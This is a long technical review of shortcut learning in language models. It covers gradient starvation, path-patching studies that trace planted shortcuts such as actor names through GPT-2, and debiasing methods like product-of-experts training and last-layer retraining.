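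When 5% of the examples are exceptions, the shortcut's weight begins to shrink at the second step, because the exceptions pull it down harder than the other examples push it up. The core feature's weight continues to grow. The model is 95% accurate after the first step and stays there until the 23rd, when the core feature outweighs the shortcut and the model gets the exceptions right.

This matches the order in Tu and colleagues' experiments, where ordinary accuracy levelled off early and the exceptions took many more passes to learn. It also agrees with the effect of removing the exceptions, and with Lovering and colleagues' finding that a model needs more exceptions when the shortcut is relatively easy to extract. But none of these studies measured the gradients in BERT, so they support the predicted behaviour more than the mechanism.

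### From two weights to a network

The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), where it describes how a frequent feature slows the learning of a rarer one. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave it a broader definition. Let sᵢ be the strength of feature i in the training data, and zⱼ* the model's response to feature j at the end of training. Feature i starves feature j if

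dzⱼ* / d(sᵢ²) < 0

so that strengthening one feature leaves the model responding less to the other. The two-weight model behaves similarly after a single step. With no shortcut at all, the core feature's gradient would be 0.378. It is 0.269 with a perfect shortcut of size 1, and 0.007 with one of size 3.

Pezeshki and colleagues proved that a stronger feature hinders the learning of a weaker one when training couples the two. The proof covers two features and two labels, and assumes a network so wide that its output is approximately linear in its parameters. They also demonstrated the effect by training an ordinary network with 500 hidden units to separate two groups of points on a plane. When a straight line could not separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they moved the groups slightly apart, so that the horizontal coordinate alone was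 enough, the network ignored the vertical one. Training longer or switching to Adam didn't change this.

Unlike the two-weight model, which is given its features, a real network also has to construct them. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a two-layer network that must do this. The inputs are lists of d values, each +1 or −1. The label is −x₁x₂, which is +1 when the first two values differ and −1 when they match, so neither value predicts it alone. The third value is the shortcut and equals the label on all but a fraction λ of the examples.

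They proved that the network learns the shortcut first, and that its weight on the shortcut initially grows exponentially. If the exceptions become rare enough as d grows (λ falling faster than 1 / log d), the network eventually gets almost all ordinary examples right and almost all exceptions wrong. This takes about as much data as the network would need to learn the core rule if there were no shortcut. When the share of exceptions stays fixed, their preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the core rule in a separate group of neurons while keeping the shortcut. The two-weight model also recovers only if there are exceptions.

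Fine-tuning doesn't start from zero weights either. *LEVI* (2024) describes a linear case in which pretraining has put weight on a misleading feature. If that feature never appears in the fine-tuning data, the gradient for its weight is always zero, so the weight doesn't change. Pretraining can also put weight on the core feature, which may be part of why RoBERTa does better than BERT on HANS.

The optimiser matters less in this example. Adam evens out the step sizes, so on data without exceptions it would move both weights equally. The shortcut would contribute three times as much as the core feature instead of nine times, but it would still determine the answer whenever the two features point to different answers.

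The two-weight model's clearest failure is its prediction that every run should end up with the same rule. Its loss has no separate valleys, so when the data contains exceptions, the model always recovers, given enough steps. But McCoy, Min and Linzen's 100 BERTs learned different rules from the same examples, and Juneja and colleagues found that further training moved some of them deeper into the cluster that did worse on HANS.

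### Measuring the pull of the exceptions

Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, measured the gradients directly in very small transformers. Each input was five whole numbers from 0 to 19, and the label was whether their sum was odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even. They varied how often the shortcut gave the right label, trained 30 models in each setting for 15,000 passes, and counted the models that at some point correctly labeled all 2,048 test examples on which the shortcut was wrong.

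| Shortcut right in training | One layer, one head | Two layers, two heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| 70% | 2 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| 90% | 0 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

When the shortcut was right 90% of the time, the two-layer models first learned the shortcut and got nearly all the exceptions wrong. Most then learned the full rule, some after a few hundred passes and others after more than 10,000. By the end of training, the gradient from the exceptions was on average about 17 times as large as that from the other examples. Chou and Hoang suggest that this larger gradient reorganised the network.

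The one-layer models did not escape the shortcut even though their ratio was about 9, so a strong pull isn't enough. A stuck model should have about that ratio, because training stalls when the two groups' total pulls cancel. With nine ordinary examples for every exception, they cancel when each exception pulls nine times as hard as an ordinary example on average.

The experiment also doesn't show that an unbalanced dataset is generally better. At 50%, the largest number gives no information about the label, and whether a sum is odd or even is hard to learn without a simpler clue. Learning the shortcut may have helped by teaching the network to tell odd numbers from even ones, which the full rule also requires. The advantage of two layers reversed in one of the study's other tasks, where the label was the remainder after dividing the sum by three. With stronger weight decay, which pulls weights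 towards zero, 15 of 21 successful models later fell back to the shortcut.

### Simplicity, frequency and the amount of data

Gradient starvation assumes that one feature is easier to learn but does not explain why. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish how well a feature predicts the label from its availability, or how easily a model can extract it from the input. They cite earlier experiments by Hermann and Lampinen in which image models sometimes relied on a feature linearly related to the label instead of a more predictive, nonlinearly related one.

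Features can also be learned at different speeds without gradient starvation. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) approximates a transformer's loss as a quadratic function of its parameters. The gradient along each principal direction of that function is the curvature times the remaining distance to the minimum. If syntactic directions have 100 times the curvature of semantic ones, and both are equally far from their minimum, the syntactic part of the gradient is 100 times as large. The paper calls this gradient starvation too, but in a quadratic model the directions evolve independently under gradient descent, so semantic learning is slow with or without the syntactic features. In the two-weight model, by contrast, learning of the other feature slows down because the shortcut has already reduced the loss.

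*Position* (2026) reviews evidence that networks first learn the average differences between classes, then correlations between pairs of inputs, and later more complex patterns. Language models similarly learn early which word tends to follow another. The paper warns that frequency might explain this order, if simple patterns are also the most frequent. Frequency within the fine-tuning data can't explain Lovering and colleagues' results, because different pairs of features needed different numbers of counterexamples in otherwise similar datasets. But a feature might be easy to extract because it was frequent in pretraining.

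Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the choice between features by the amount of data. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. A rule p costs L(p) bits to state, and each of the N examples then costs some extra bits wherever the rule predicts its label imperfectly:

total cost = L(p) + N × (average extra bits per example)

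A shortcut that is right 95% of the time leaves 0.286 bits of uncertainty per label, while a core feature that is always right leaves none. If the core rule takes 1,000 more bits to state, it gives a shorter total description of the rule and the labels after 1,000 / 0.286, or about 3,500, examples. For a shortcut that is right 99% of the time, this takes about 12,400 examples. If the shortcut has no exceptions, the core rule never gives the shorter description.

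They tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, where the network had to judge whether a digit was below or above 5 and could use its colour as a shortcut. As the theory predicts, networks switched from colour to shape when given more data. But more data can also do harm. Watermarks that helped predict the label were worth learning only with a large dataset, so a smaller one kept the network from relying on them. The theory describes what an ideal learner would choose, not how training gets there, so it doesn't explain why BERTs trained on the same examples differ.

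### Accidental shortcuts in larger models

Newer language models also learn some features more readily than others. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) measured how linearly each of 17 relations was represented in pretrained models, and how well each relation generalised after fine-tuning. The two measures had a correlation of 0.85 to 0.94 in seven models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. This supports the idea that what fine-tuning learns depends on what pretraining makes accessible, but the study did not test a core feature competing with a shortcut. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) followed up Lovering and colleagues' work and found a similar bias when models are trained with a reward instead of labelled answers.

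Making a model larger does not reliably stop it from relying on shortcuts. In one experiment, *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) trained three Llama models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers to an instruction-following task. When the share of training examples with a misleading cue rose from 10% to 90%, accuracy fell by 4.2 points in the 70-billion-parameter model, 3.2 in the 8-billion one and 1.6 in the 3-billion one. Drops this small could partly be due to chance, but the largest model showed no sign of being better protected.

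Large models can learn shortcuts that nobody planted. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examined the Tülu3 models, which have 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and were fine-tuned on the same examples. All three had learned several accidental patterns from that data, though the smallest followed them most consistently. The models gave shorter answers in Malay and Indonesian, left out the usual opening sentence when a request contained "Write a Python function", and changed the format of a mathematical solution when the question came with a character's backstory.

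## Tracing a shortcut through the network

Researchers can plant a shortcut in the training data to test when a model will learn it, but this doesn't show which parts of the network carry it. To find those parts, they can replace the planted cue with a neutral one and trace the resulting change through the network, from the input to the answer.

### Path patching

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) introduced path patching to study how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer decoder, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". It measured the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by the difference between their logits, the scores a model gives tokens before the softmax. This difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. The average difference was 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable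 as "John".

Apart from the effect of normalisation, the contributions of different components to a logit difference simply add up. If z is a component's output at the last token, and W_A and W_B are the vectors that produce the scores of tokens A and B, its direct contribution is

LD(z) = z · (W_A − W_B)

The same attention head can change a probability a lot or hardly at all, depending on how confident the model already is, so the choice of measure can change which parts of the model look important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) traced facts through the MLPs of GPT-2 XL and found that the last token of the subject stood out much more when effects were measured in probability than in logit difference.

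Patching needs two inputs that differ only in the feature of interest. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Swapping activations between them picks out the parts that handle the landmark and leaves out those that respond to any English sentence. But a patched component affects everything after it. Path patching limits the change to one route, from a sender to a receiver:

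1. Run the model on the original input and store all the activations.
2. Do the same with the altered input.
3. Run the original input again with the sender's output taken from the altered run. Hold every other head at its original value, recompute the MLPs, and record what the receiver would now get as input.
4. Run the original input a last time, give the receiver the recorded input, let everything after it change, and measure the logit difference.

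If the receiver is the model's final output, the third run already gives the answer.

Suppose ordinary patching of an early MLP changes the logit difference by 1.5. The MLP might write evidence for the answer itself, or a late head might read the MLP's output and pass it on. Patching only the direct route from the MLP to the output gives the whole 1.5 in the first case and zero in the second, where the effect appears on the route through the head.

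Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output in this way and found 26 heads that together produced 87% of the logit difference. These heads identify the right name partly by ruling out the one that occurs twice, which suggested that repeating the right name could make the model fail. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%. With an extra sentence about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%.

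### Actor names in film reviews

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, applied path patching to a shortcut they had planted. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify 24,862 film reviews, each cut to two sentences, as positive or negative. In a few of the reviews, they replaced an actor's name with that of a "good" actor, who appeared only in positive reviews, or a "bad" actor, who appeared only in negative ones. They chose the four pairs of actors arbitrarily, and one pair was Tom Hanks (good) and Nicolas Cage (bad).

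The main setting used 72 such reviews, about 0.3% of the training data (the paper gives 0.03% in one place). The researchers tested the models on about 10,000 reviews, using each review three times: with the original name, with the good actor's name and with the bad actor's name. The table gives the accuracy averaged over four models, one for each pair of actors.

| Review | Good actor | Original actor | Bad actor |
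|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

When the name conflicted with the review, accuracy fell by an average of 33 points. On negative reviews with the good actor, the models did much worse than guessing. Even with the original names, they averaged only 77% accuracy, probably because two sentences often leave the reviewer's opinion unclear. A name may have less effect in a full review.

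The effect depended strongly on how many reviews contained a planted name. These figures are for negative reviews, and each row again covers four models.

| Share of training reviews with a planted name | Original actor, mean | Good actor, mean | Good actor, lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 75.5% | 74.8% | 59.0%, 85.1% |
| 0.03% | 74.9% | 73.2% | 69.5%, 77.0% |
| 0.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 53.7%, 79.3% |
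| 0.3% | 69.9% | 33.4% | 15.7%, 55.9% |
| 1% | 76.8% | 3.6% | 1.3%, 7.3% |

At 0.01%, or two or three reviews, the good actor's name made almost no difference on average. The actors' reputations, which GPT-2 may have picked up in pretraining, therefore cannot explain the large effects at higher frequencies. At 0.1%, two of the models lost about 15 points and the other two lost less than one, so a model may or may not learn the shortcut at this frequency.

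The name still lowered accuracy when it was an imperfect predictor. At a frequency of 0.1%, accuracy on the conflicting reviews fell by four points when a fifth of the reviews with a planted name had the opposite label. This drop is small given how much the models varied at that frequency.

Seventy-two reviews were enough to teach GPT-2 a shortcut, but a few hundred counterexamples in MNLI did not stop BERT from relying on word overlap. This fits Lovering and colleagues' account of extractability, because a name is always the same few tokens and easy to detect.

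### From the name to the label

To trace the shortcut, Eshuijs and colleagues replaced the bad actor's name in 200 positive reviews with a random name of the same gender and number of tokens. Head 11.2 had the largest direct effect on the label, followed by 10.10 and 10.6. (The first number is the layer, counted from zero, so 11.2 is in the last layer.) Head 11.2 attended more to the planted name than to random names, and its output for the planted name pushed the label further. No MLP had much direct effect. When the researchers measured effects on the label that passed through these heads, the first MLP mattered most, and many later MLPs contributed.

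They propose that the MLPs add information about the actor to the name's representation, and that the late heads read this information and carry it to the last token, where the model predicts the label. The evidence is stronger for the heads than for the MLPs, because the experiments did not test what the MLPs add. The first MLP may simply process every word. Wang and colleagues found that it was the only MLP in GPT-2 small whose removal by itself seriously hurt the model's ability to complete their sentences.

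A second experiment tested whether this circuit is sufficient. The researchers gave the model a review with a random name and inserted the activations for the bad actor's name along the route from the first MLP to the late heads and from those heads to the output.

| Review | Random name | Bad actor | Random name with the circuit patched in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 83.1% | 63.5% | 72.1% |
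| Negative | 72.2% | 88.8% | 83.6% |

The circuit reproduced 57% of the name's effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones. Other paths, which could include the later MLPs, must account for the rest.

Switching off the late heads had a larger effect than the patch, reducing the average drop in accuracy on conflicting reviews from 30 points to 6. This may be because removing a head blocks everything it would have read from the name, whichever MLP supplied it. Accuracy with the original names changed by less than a point. Most of the remaining drop came from the good actor's name, which still lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 11.3 points, compared with 40.9 before, while the bad actor's effect on positive reviews fell from 19.6 points to 0.8. Other late heads may carry the good actor's name, or may compensate for the missing ones.

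The leading heads also differed between models. Head 11.2 was among the top three for three of the four pairs of actors. When planted names were rarer, the effect was spread over more components.

The heads were probably not a random selection. Wang and colleagues had identified three heads in GPT-2 small that copy names to the output, and eight backups, including 10.10, 10.6 and 11.2, that take over when those three are disabled. The top three heads for each of the four pairs of actors fill 12 places, and eight of those belong to heads on these two lists. A random choice among the last three layers would give about four. Neither paper mentions this overlap, but it suggests that fine-tuning gave a new use to heads that could already read names. Alternatively, these heads may just strongly influence the output in any task. Patching them in GPT-2 before fine-tuning, with the same reviews, would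 help to distinguish the two explanations.

Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that the late heads make a premature decision that bypasses the context. This describes the evidence from the name better than it describes the decision. In a decoder, a name's representation cannot include information from later words, so whatever it contributes to the label is computed without them. But the late heads act at the last token and in the last layers, when the rest of the review is also available. Showing that they bypass the context would require checking that their contribution stays the same when the rest of the review changes.

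### Scoring words by what the heads read

The circuit suggested a way to look for shortcuts without knowing them in advance. Head-based token attribution (HTA) first selects the heads whose output favours one label by more than a set threshold. It then gives each token i the score

score(i) = Σ aᵢ LD(xᵢ W_VO)

where the sum runs over the selected heads, aᵢ is the attention from the last token to token i, xᵢ is the token's vector as it enters the head's layer, and W_VO combines the head's value and output matrices. If a head gives a surname a weight of 0.4, and would shift the logit difference by −5 if it attended to nothing else, the surname scores −2. A neutral word with the same weight but a possible shift of −0.1 scores only −0.04.

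Eshuijs and colleagues compared HTA with two established methods on 1,000 positive reviews, testing each review with the bad actor's name and with a random name. LIME deletes words at random and fits a simple model to the changes in the prediction. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. HTA and LIME were about equally good at scoring planted names higher than random ones, and both did better than integrated gradients. HTA left a wider gap between the two sets of scores, which makes it easier to choose a cut-off, and it needs only one run of the model, compared with a thousand or more for LIME. But the test compared names only with other names, so it does not show how often HTA would wrongly flag an ordinary word.

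In one review without a planted name, HTA gave its highest score to the "10" in "Rating: 4/10", while LIME scored "vampire" highest and integrated gradients scored "annoy" highest. A written rating is a real shortcut in film reviews, since a model that finds it doesn't have to understand the text. But HTA can mislead in other cases. If a model gathers the meaning of a sentence at its full stop, HTA will give the full stop a high score and miss the words that mattered.

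### Shortcuts beside correct processing

A model can have a shortcut and still compute the right answer elsewhere in the network. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied six pretrained models with around 7 billion parameters each, none of them fine-tuned. The study used 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", with the expected answers "frog" and "dog".

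The models scored the right answer above the wrong one on 92% to 97% of the positive prompts but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones, where guessing would give 50%. Yet in at least 95% of pairs, the negation shifted the logit difference in the right direction. If the logit for "frog" exceeds the logit for "dog" by 4 without the negation and by 1 with it, "not" has affected the output, but the model still gives the wrong answer.

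The researchers then let the last token attend only to itself and the first token from a chosen layer upwards. This raised accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama 3.1 and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral. They reported results for each model's best layer, which they chose using the same prompts, but that choice alone is unlikely to explain gains this large.

Blocking attention around layer 14 made Llama worse at handling negation, while blocking it around layer 17 made Llama better. The attention outputs near layer 14 often favoured words that fitted the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas". Near layer 17, attention seems to promote words associated with the phrase whether or not it is negated. Zhou and colleagues call the parts responsible shortcut attention heads, but they switched off whole layers of attention rather than single heads. About a third of the negated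 prompts still failed.

They trace this shortcut to pretraining. Across successive checkpoints of OLMo-2, accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply early on, then recovered and levelled off. The model apparently learned which words go together before it learned to let "not" override those associations. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers measured accuracy at the checkpoints without switching off any part of the model. If they are right, a model can bring a shortcut into fine-tuning even when the task's data contains none.

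*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar conflict in models that make mistakes when closing brackets in code. Some heads and neurons reliably favour the correct bracket, and the models err when less reliable ones outweigh them.

In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (2026) studied Laya, a 28-layer encoder that chooses between options, each with a short name and a description. To test whether a fine-tuned version relied on the names as a shortcut, they moved every name onto another option's description. The model chose the option with the right name but the wrong description on 59% of 951 questions. Laya scores each option at a marker token placed in front of it. On a sample of 320 questions, preventing these markers from attending to the names in layers 14 to 17 reduced the rate of such choices from 67% to 16%, while accuracy with the names in their proper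 places stayed at 90%.

Fine-tuning with shuffled names lowered shortcut use to 11%. When the researchers blocked these models' attention to the descriptions, it rose back to 56–58%. The models were therefore still using the names, but the descriptions normally outweighed them.

### Detectors inferred from attention maps

In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026) looked for the sources of errors in phishing detection. They fine-tuned three models on a mixture of three email collections. Gemma 2 9B reached an F1 score of 0.913, a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model reached 0.838, and Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.665.

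The researchers used SHAP to see which words the Gemma model relied on. SHAP estimates a word's contribution by averaging its effect on the prediction when it is added to different subsets of the other words. In a newsletter that the model misclassified as legitimate, "Security" and "Industry News" outweighed "FREE" and "SPONSOR". The researchers concluded that the model associates a formal, professional style with legitimacy. SHAP measures how the output responds to changes in the input, so this is reasonable evidence about that newsletter, but the wider conclusion is based on a few examples inspected by hand. The labels may also be unreliable, since the model's high-confidence predictions contradicted 18% of them, though no person checked most of those cases.

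They then compared attention maps for pairs of emails, one ordinary and one with a single suspicious feature added. In one head, the tokens of a numerical web address attended along the diagonal, and the word "here" attended to the start of the address. They named this head the "Suspicious Link Detector" and described the map as evidence of a direct causal link. They labeled two other heads as detectors of threats and generic greetings.

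Bobe and colleagues observed how the head responded when they changed the email, but did not test whether changing the head would alter the verdict. Adding a link alters attention in many heads, including some whose output has no effect on the answer. A head can give a token 90% of its attention and contribute nothing if the token's value vector has no component that later layers use. Diagonal attention is also one of the most common patterns in BERT, regardless of the text. Comparing two emails also does not show that fine-tuning created the detector, since the head may behave the same way in the pretrained model. A path-patching experiment would take the head's output from the ordinary email, insert it while the model reads the suspicious one, and measure whether the verdict moves towards "legitimate".

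Khan and colleagues compared the amount of attention to option names with the effect of intervening. The two had a rank correlation of 0.73 across layers but only 0.01 across individual heads. An attention map could have helped a researcher find roughly the right layers of Laya, but not choose a head.

### Cues that no single word contains

Actor names and option names are easy to trace because they occupy known tokens and a researcher can replace them without changing the rest of the text. Word overlap is harder to trace because it is a relation between two sentences, such as the premise "The judge called the lawyer" and the hypothesis "The lawyer called the judge" in McCoy and colleagues' test. No word in either sentence favours "entailment" by itself, so scoring tokens one at a time would not obviously reveal the overlap.

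The altered input is also harder to build. Changing "lawyer" to "singer" in the hypothesis reduces the overlap and keeps the correct label, but it introduces a person who isn't in the premise, which is a legitimate reason to reject the hypothesis. Patching would then pick up the parts of the network that respond to the new person along with those that measure overlap. Using synonyms would avoid this problem but change several tokens at once. The heads that Kovaleva and colleagues found attending to repeated words would be natural senders to try first.

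BERT is also harder to trace because every token can draw on both sentences from the first layer. Eshuijs and colleagues chose a decoder partly to avoid this. The experiments on Laya show that researchers can still trace a cue through an encoder, but the effect was spread over many heads. The most important head accounted for 8.8 points, and the top ten for 29% of the summed effect, so Laya had no equivalent of GPT-2's head 11.2. Before starting, Khan and colleagues predicted from earlier work on BERT-like models that Laya would read the names in the first third of its layers. That prediction failed, as did eight of the other 11 they could score.

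Even for simple behaviours, a plausible circuit may explain less than it seems to. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, propose a strict measure:

proportion explained = 1 − (change when only the supposedly unimportant paths receive a different input) / (change when all paths do)

Like Michel and colleagues' importance score, this measure averages absolute changes over examples. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the standard explanation of induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed it the first time. In a two-layer model without MLPs, the explanation accounted for 28% of the heads' effect, and adding more paths raised this to 49%. The 57% and 69% for the actor-name circuit are changes in overall accuracy, so they would be the same even if the patch changed the labels of different reviews from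 those the name affects.

A circuit that reproduces most of a behaviour can also be incomplete. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal affected their 26-head circuit and the full model differently. In the worst case, the circuit's logit difference was 3.09 away from the model's, compared with 0.46 when nothing was removed.

The circuit a researcher finds also depends on the method. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports that two automated methods applied to the same task produced circuits that shared, on average, 23% of their combined components. One of these methods, applied to two different tasks, produced circuits that shared 56%. A list of heads from a single method may therefore reflect the method more than the task, so researchers need to check it by switching the heads off.

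## Removing a shortcut

Eshuijs and colleagues traced the effect of actor names in GPT-2 to a few late attention heads, and could remove most of that effect by switching those heads off. Most remedies for shortcuts don't require locating the shortcut in the network. They change the loss, the training data or the final classifier, and whether they work is evidence about what the model had learned. If a BERT model that relies on word overlap improves when researchers retrain only its last layer, the rest of the network must already have represented something better than overlap. If researchers have to retrain the whole network to get an improvement, the earlier layers may not have represented anything better.

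### Training beside a shortcut-only classifier

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first trained a small classifier that could use only the shortcut. For MNLI, the classifier's inputs were five measures of how closely the hypothesis's words match the premise's. Let b be the probabilities it gives to the labels, and b_y the probability it gives to the correct label. Reweighting multiplies the main model's loss on each example by 1 − b_y, so examples the shortcut already solves count for less.

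Suppose that 80 of every 100 pairs with complete word overlap are entailments, and that the small classifier gives each of the 100 a probability of 0.8 for entailment and 0.1 for each of the other labels. The 80 entailed pairs then have a weight of 0.2 each, 16 in total, and the 20 exceptions have a weight of 0.9 each, 18 in total, so overlap no longer favours entailment.

Product-of-experts training combines the small classifier's probabilities with the main model's, p:

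p̂ = softmax(log p + log b)

To get the combined prediction p̂, the method multiplies the probabilities that the main model and the small classifier give each label, then rescales the results to add up to one. Training updates only the main model to minimise the loss of p̂. The researchers then discard the small classifier and test the main model alone.

In the same example, a main model that ignores overlap gives each label a probability of one third, so p̂ equals b. The average gradient on the entailment score is the share of entailed pairs minus the predicted probability, 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, so the main model gains nothing by learning the shortcut. If it copied the small classifier anyway, p̂ would give entailment 97%, and the loss on the exceptions would rise by more than the loss on the other pairs would fall. The method uses gradient starvation, since the small classifier has already lowered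 the loss as far as the shortcut can.

| Training of BERT-base | HANS | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.4% | 84.2% |
| Reweighting | 69.2% | 83.5% |
| Product of experts | 67.9% | 83.0% |
| Product with a learned weight on b | 64.0% | 84.3% |
| The same, with a penalty for ignoring b | 66.2% | 84.0% |

Always answering "entailment" scores 50% on HANS, so both main methods helped, though they lowered the MNLI score by about a point. But Clark and colleagues noticed large differences between runs, and they used the test data to choose the strength of the penalty in the last row. They also point out that the methods reduce the effective amount of training data, because the main model learns less from every example that the shortcut solves.

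Two artificial shortcuts, tested on an older recurrent model, show where each method fails. In one, a token at the start of the hypothesis almost always ruled out one label without favouring either of the others. The small classifier assigned the correct label a probability of about 50% on nearly every example, so reweighting had little effect. When the tokens were random at test time, accuracy was 68.1% after ordinary training, 70.4% with reweighting and 77.3% with the product.

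In the other case, a second token indicated to the main model when the first was unreliable. During product training, the main model then learned to cancel the small classifier's contribution. On the examples where the first token was unreliable, it gave the label that the cue indicated an average probability of 22.5%, compared with 33% for a model that ignored the cue. So a model can still use the shortcut after product training, but as evidence against the label it indicates. Learning how much weight to give b on each example fixed this.

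### Gains from a classifier that cannot see the overlap

He, Zha and Wang (2019) arrived at the same product independently in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*. They tried three small classifiers with BERT-base. The HANS columns give F1 scores for pairs whose premise does not entail the hypothesis.

| What the small classifier uses | MNLI accuracy | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
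|---|---|---|---|---|
| No small classifier | 84.5 | 7.8 | 0.4 | 11.9 |
| The hypothesis alone | 84.3 | 79.8 | 23.7 | 40.8 |
| The words of both sentences, without their order | 82.1 | 75.2 | 29.5 | 40.3 |
| Chosen features, including overlap and negation | 81.7 | 70.9 | 41.2 | 61.0 |

The classifier with chosen features helped most on the subsequence and constituent cases in HANS, as expected if the method removes the shortcut that the classifier captures. The lexical overlap result does not fit this explanation, because the largest gain there came from a classifier that reads only the hypothesis and so cannot detect word overlap.

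One possible reason is that He et al. trained the ordinary BERT for four passes through the data and the others for eight, because product training converged slowly. Tu et al. found that BERT's HANS accuracy keeps rising until about the tenth pass. Chance could also contribute, since McCoy, Min and Linzen's 100 BERTs varied a lot on the same pairs. An ordinary BERT trained for eight passes with several seeds would have been a better control.

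He and colleagues also tried deleting every training example that the small classifier got right. With the chosen features, BERT's MNLI accuracy fell to 51.7%, and it labelled nearly all the HANS pairs "not entailed". In the remaining examples, overlap indicated that the hypothesis did not follow, so BERT had learned the opposite shortcut.

Product training and reweighting add no sentences to MNLI, so BERT's improvement must come from the original examples and what it learned in pretraining. These experiments don't show whether the ordinarily fine-tuned model already represented what it needed to improve, because they start again from the pretrained model.

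### The shortcut is easier to read afterwards

A model might do better on HANS because it has stopped representing word overlap, or because it still represents overlap but no longer treats it as proof of entailment. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) used linear probes on the CLS vector to distinguish these explanations. One probe was trained to predict whether every word of the hypothesis also appeared in the premise.

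They measured how easily the probe learned this by its compression, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels by guessing divided by the number needed with the probe's help. A higher value means the information is easier to extract. The measure is based on the same minimum description length that Lovering and colleagues used. The last column gives accuracy on HANS's unentailed lexical-overlap pairs, averaged over five seeds.

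| BERT-base | Compression | Probe accuracy | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | 59.7% | – |
| Pretrained | 1.9 | 77.4% | – |
| Fine-tuned on MNLI as usual | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% |
| Product of experts, with overlap features | 4.0 | 91.7% | 65.3% |
| Reweighting, with a very small BERT as the shortcut-only model | 4.8 | 93.6% | 75.3% |

BERT evidently retained the overlap shortcut after debiasing. Ordinary fine-tuning made overlap easier for the probe to extract, and the debiasing methods made it easier still. When the researchers raised the exponent γ in one method's example weights, (1 − b_y)^γ, from 1 to 4, overlap became easier to extract at each step.

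This makes sense if the model has to detect cases where the shortcut might give the wrong answer. Detecting that the words match and then checking their order would help it reject "The lawyer visited the doctors" as a consequence of "The doctors visited the lawyer". A model that had learned to cancel the cue, as in Clark and colleagues' artificial example, would also have to represent it. The probe can't distinguish these explanations because it doesn't show how the model uses the information it represents. Erasing the overlap information from each model and retesting the model on HANS would be more informative.

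The debiased models scored about the same as the ordinary model on nine probes for linguistic properties, such as tense and whether the subject is singular or plural, so debiasing had not improved their representations in general.

The pattern has exceptions. On SNLI, two of the debiased models did better than the ordinary one on HANS even though overlap was slightly harder to extract from them. Extractability and robustness were positively correlated across models in six of seven comparisons, but each comparison covered only six to eight models, too few for any single correlation to be statistically significant. The seventh correlation, for negation words in MNLI, was negative (−0.26). In that comparison, debiasing made negation words easier to extract even from models that did no better on the difficult examples.

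### A new last layer

The reverse question is whether a model that relies on a shortcut also represents the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) proposed a direct test in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They train a network normally on all the data, then replace its last layer and train only the new layer on a much smaller set in which the groups are equally common. For word overlap, the four groups would be entailed and unentailed pairs, each with and without complete overlap.

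The two-weight model shows why retraining the weights on balanced data can remove a shortcut. Its core feature had size 1 and its shortcut size 3, and training on data where the shortcut was nearly always right gave the shortcut most of the influence. If we keep the features, reset the weights to zero, and retrain on data where the shortcut is right half the time, the shortcut's first gradient is 0.5 × 3 × (0.5 − 0.5), which is zero. The core feature's first gradient is 0.5, so only its weight grows.

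Retraining the last layer while keeping the rest of the network frozen gave the networks much of the robustness they had lacked. The method came from the observation that image classifiers learn features of both the object and its background, but it was also tested on two text datasets, MNLI and a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. Since the new layer can only reweight features that the frozen network computes, the gain in robustness means that the core feature was already available and the old layer gave it too little weight.

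Fine-tuning probably made that feature much easier to read from BERT, since a classifier trained on the frozen pretrained model does poorly on MNLI. So ordinary fine-tuning can teach a model a lot about the task even when the finished model relies on the shortcut for its answers.

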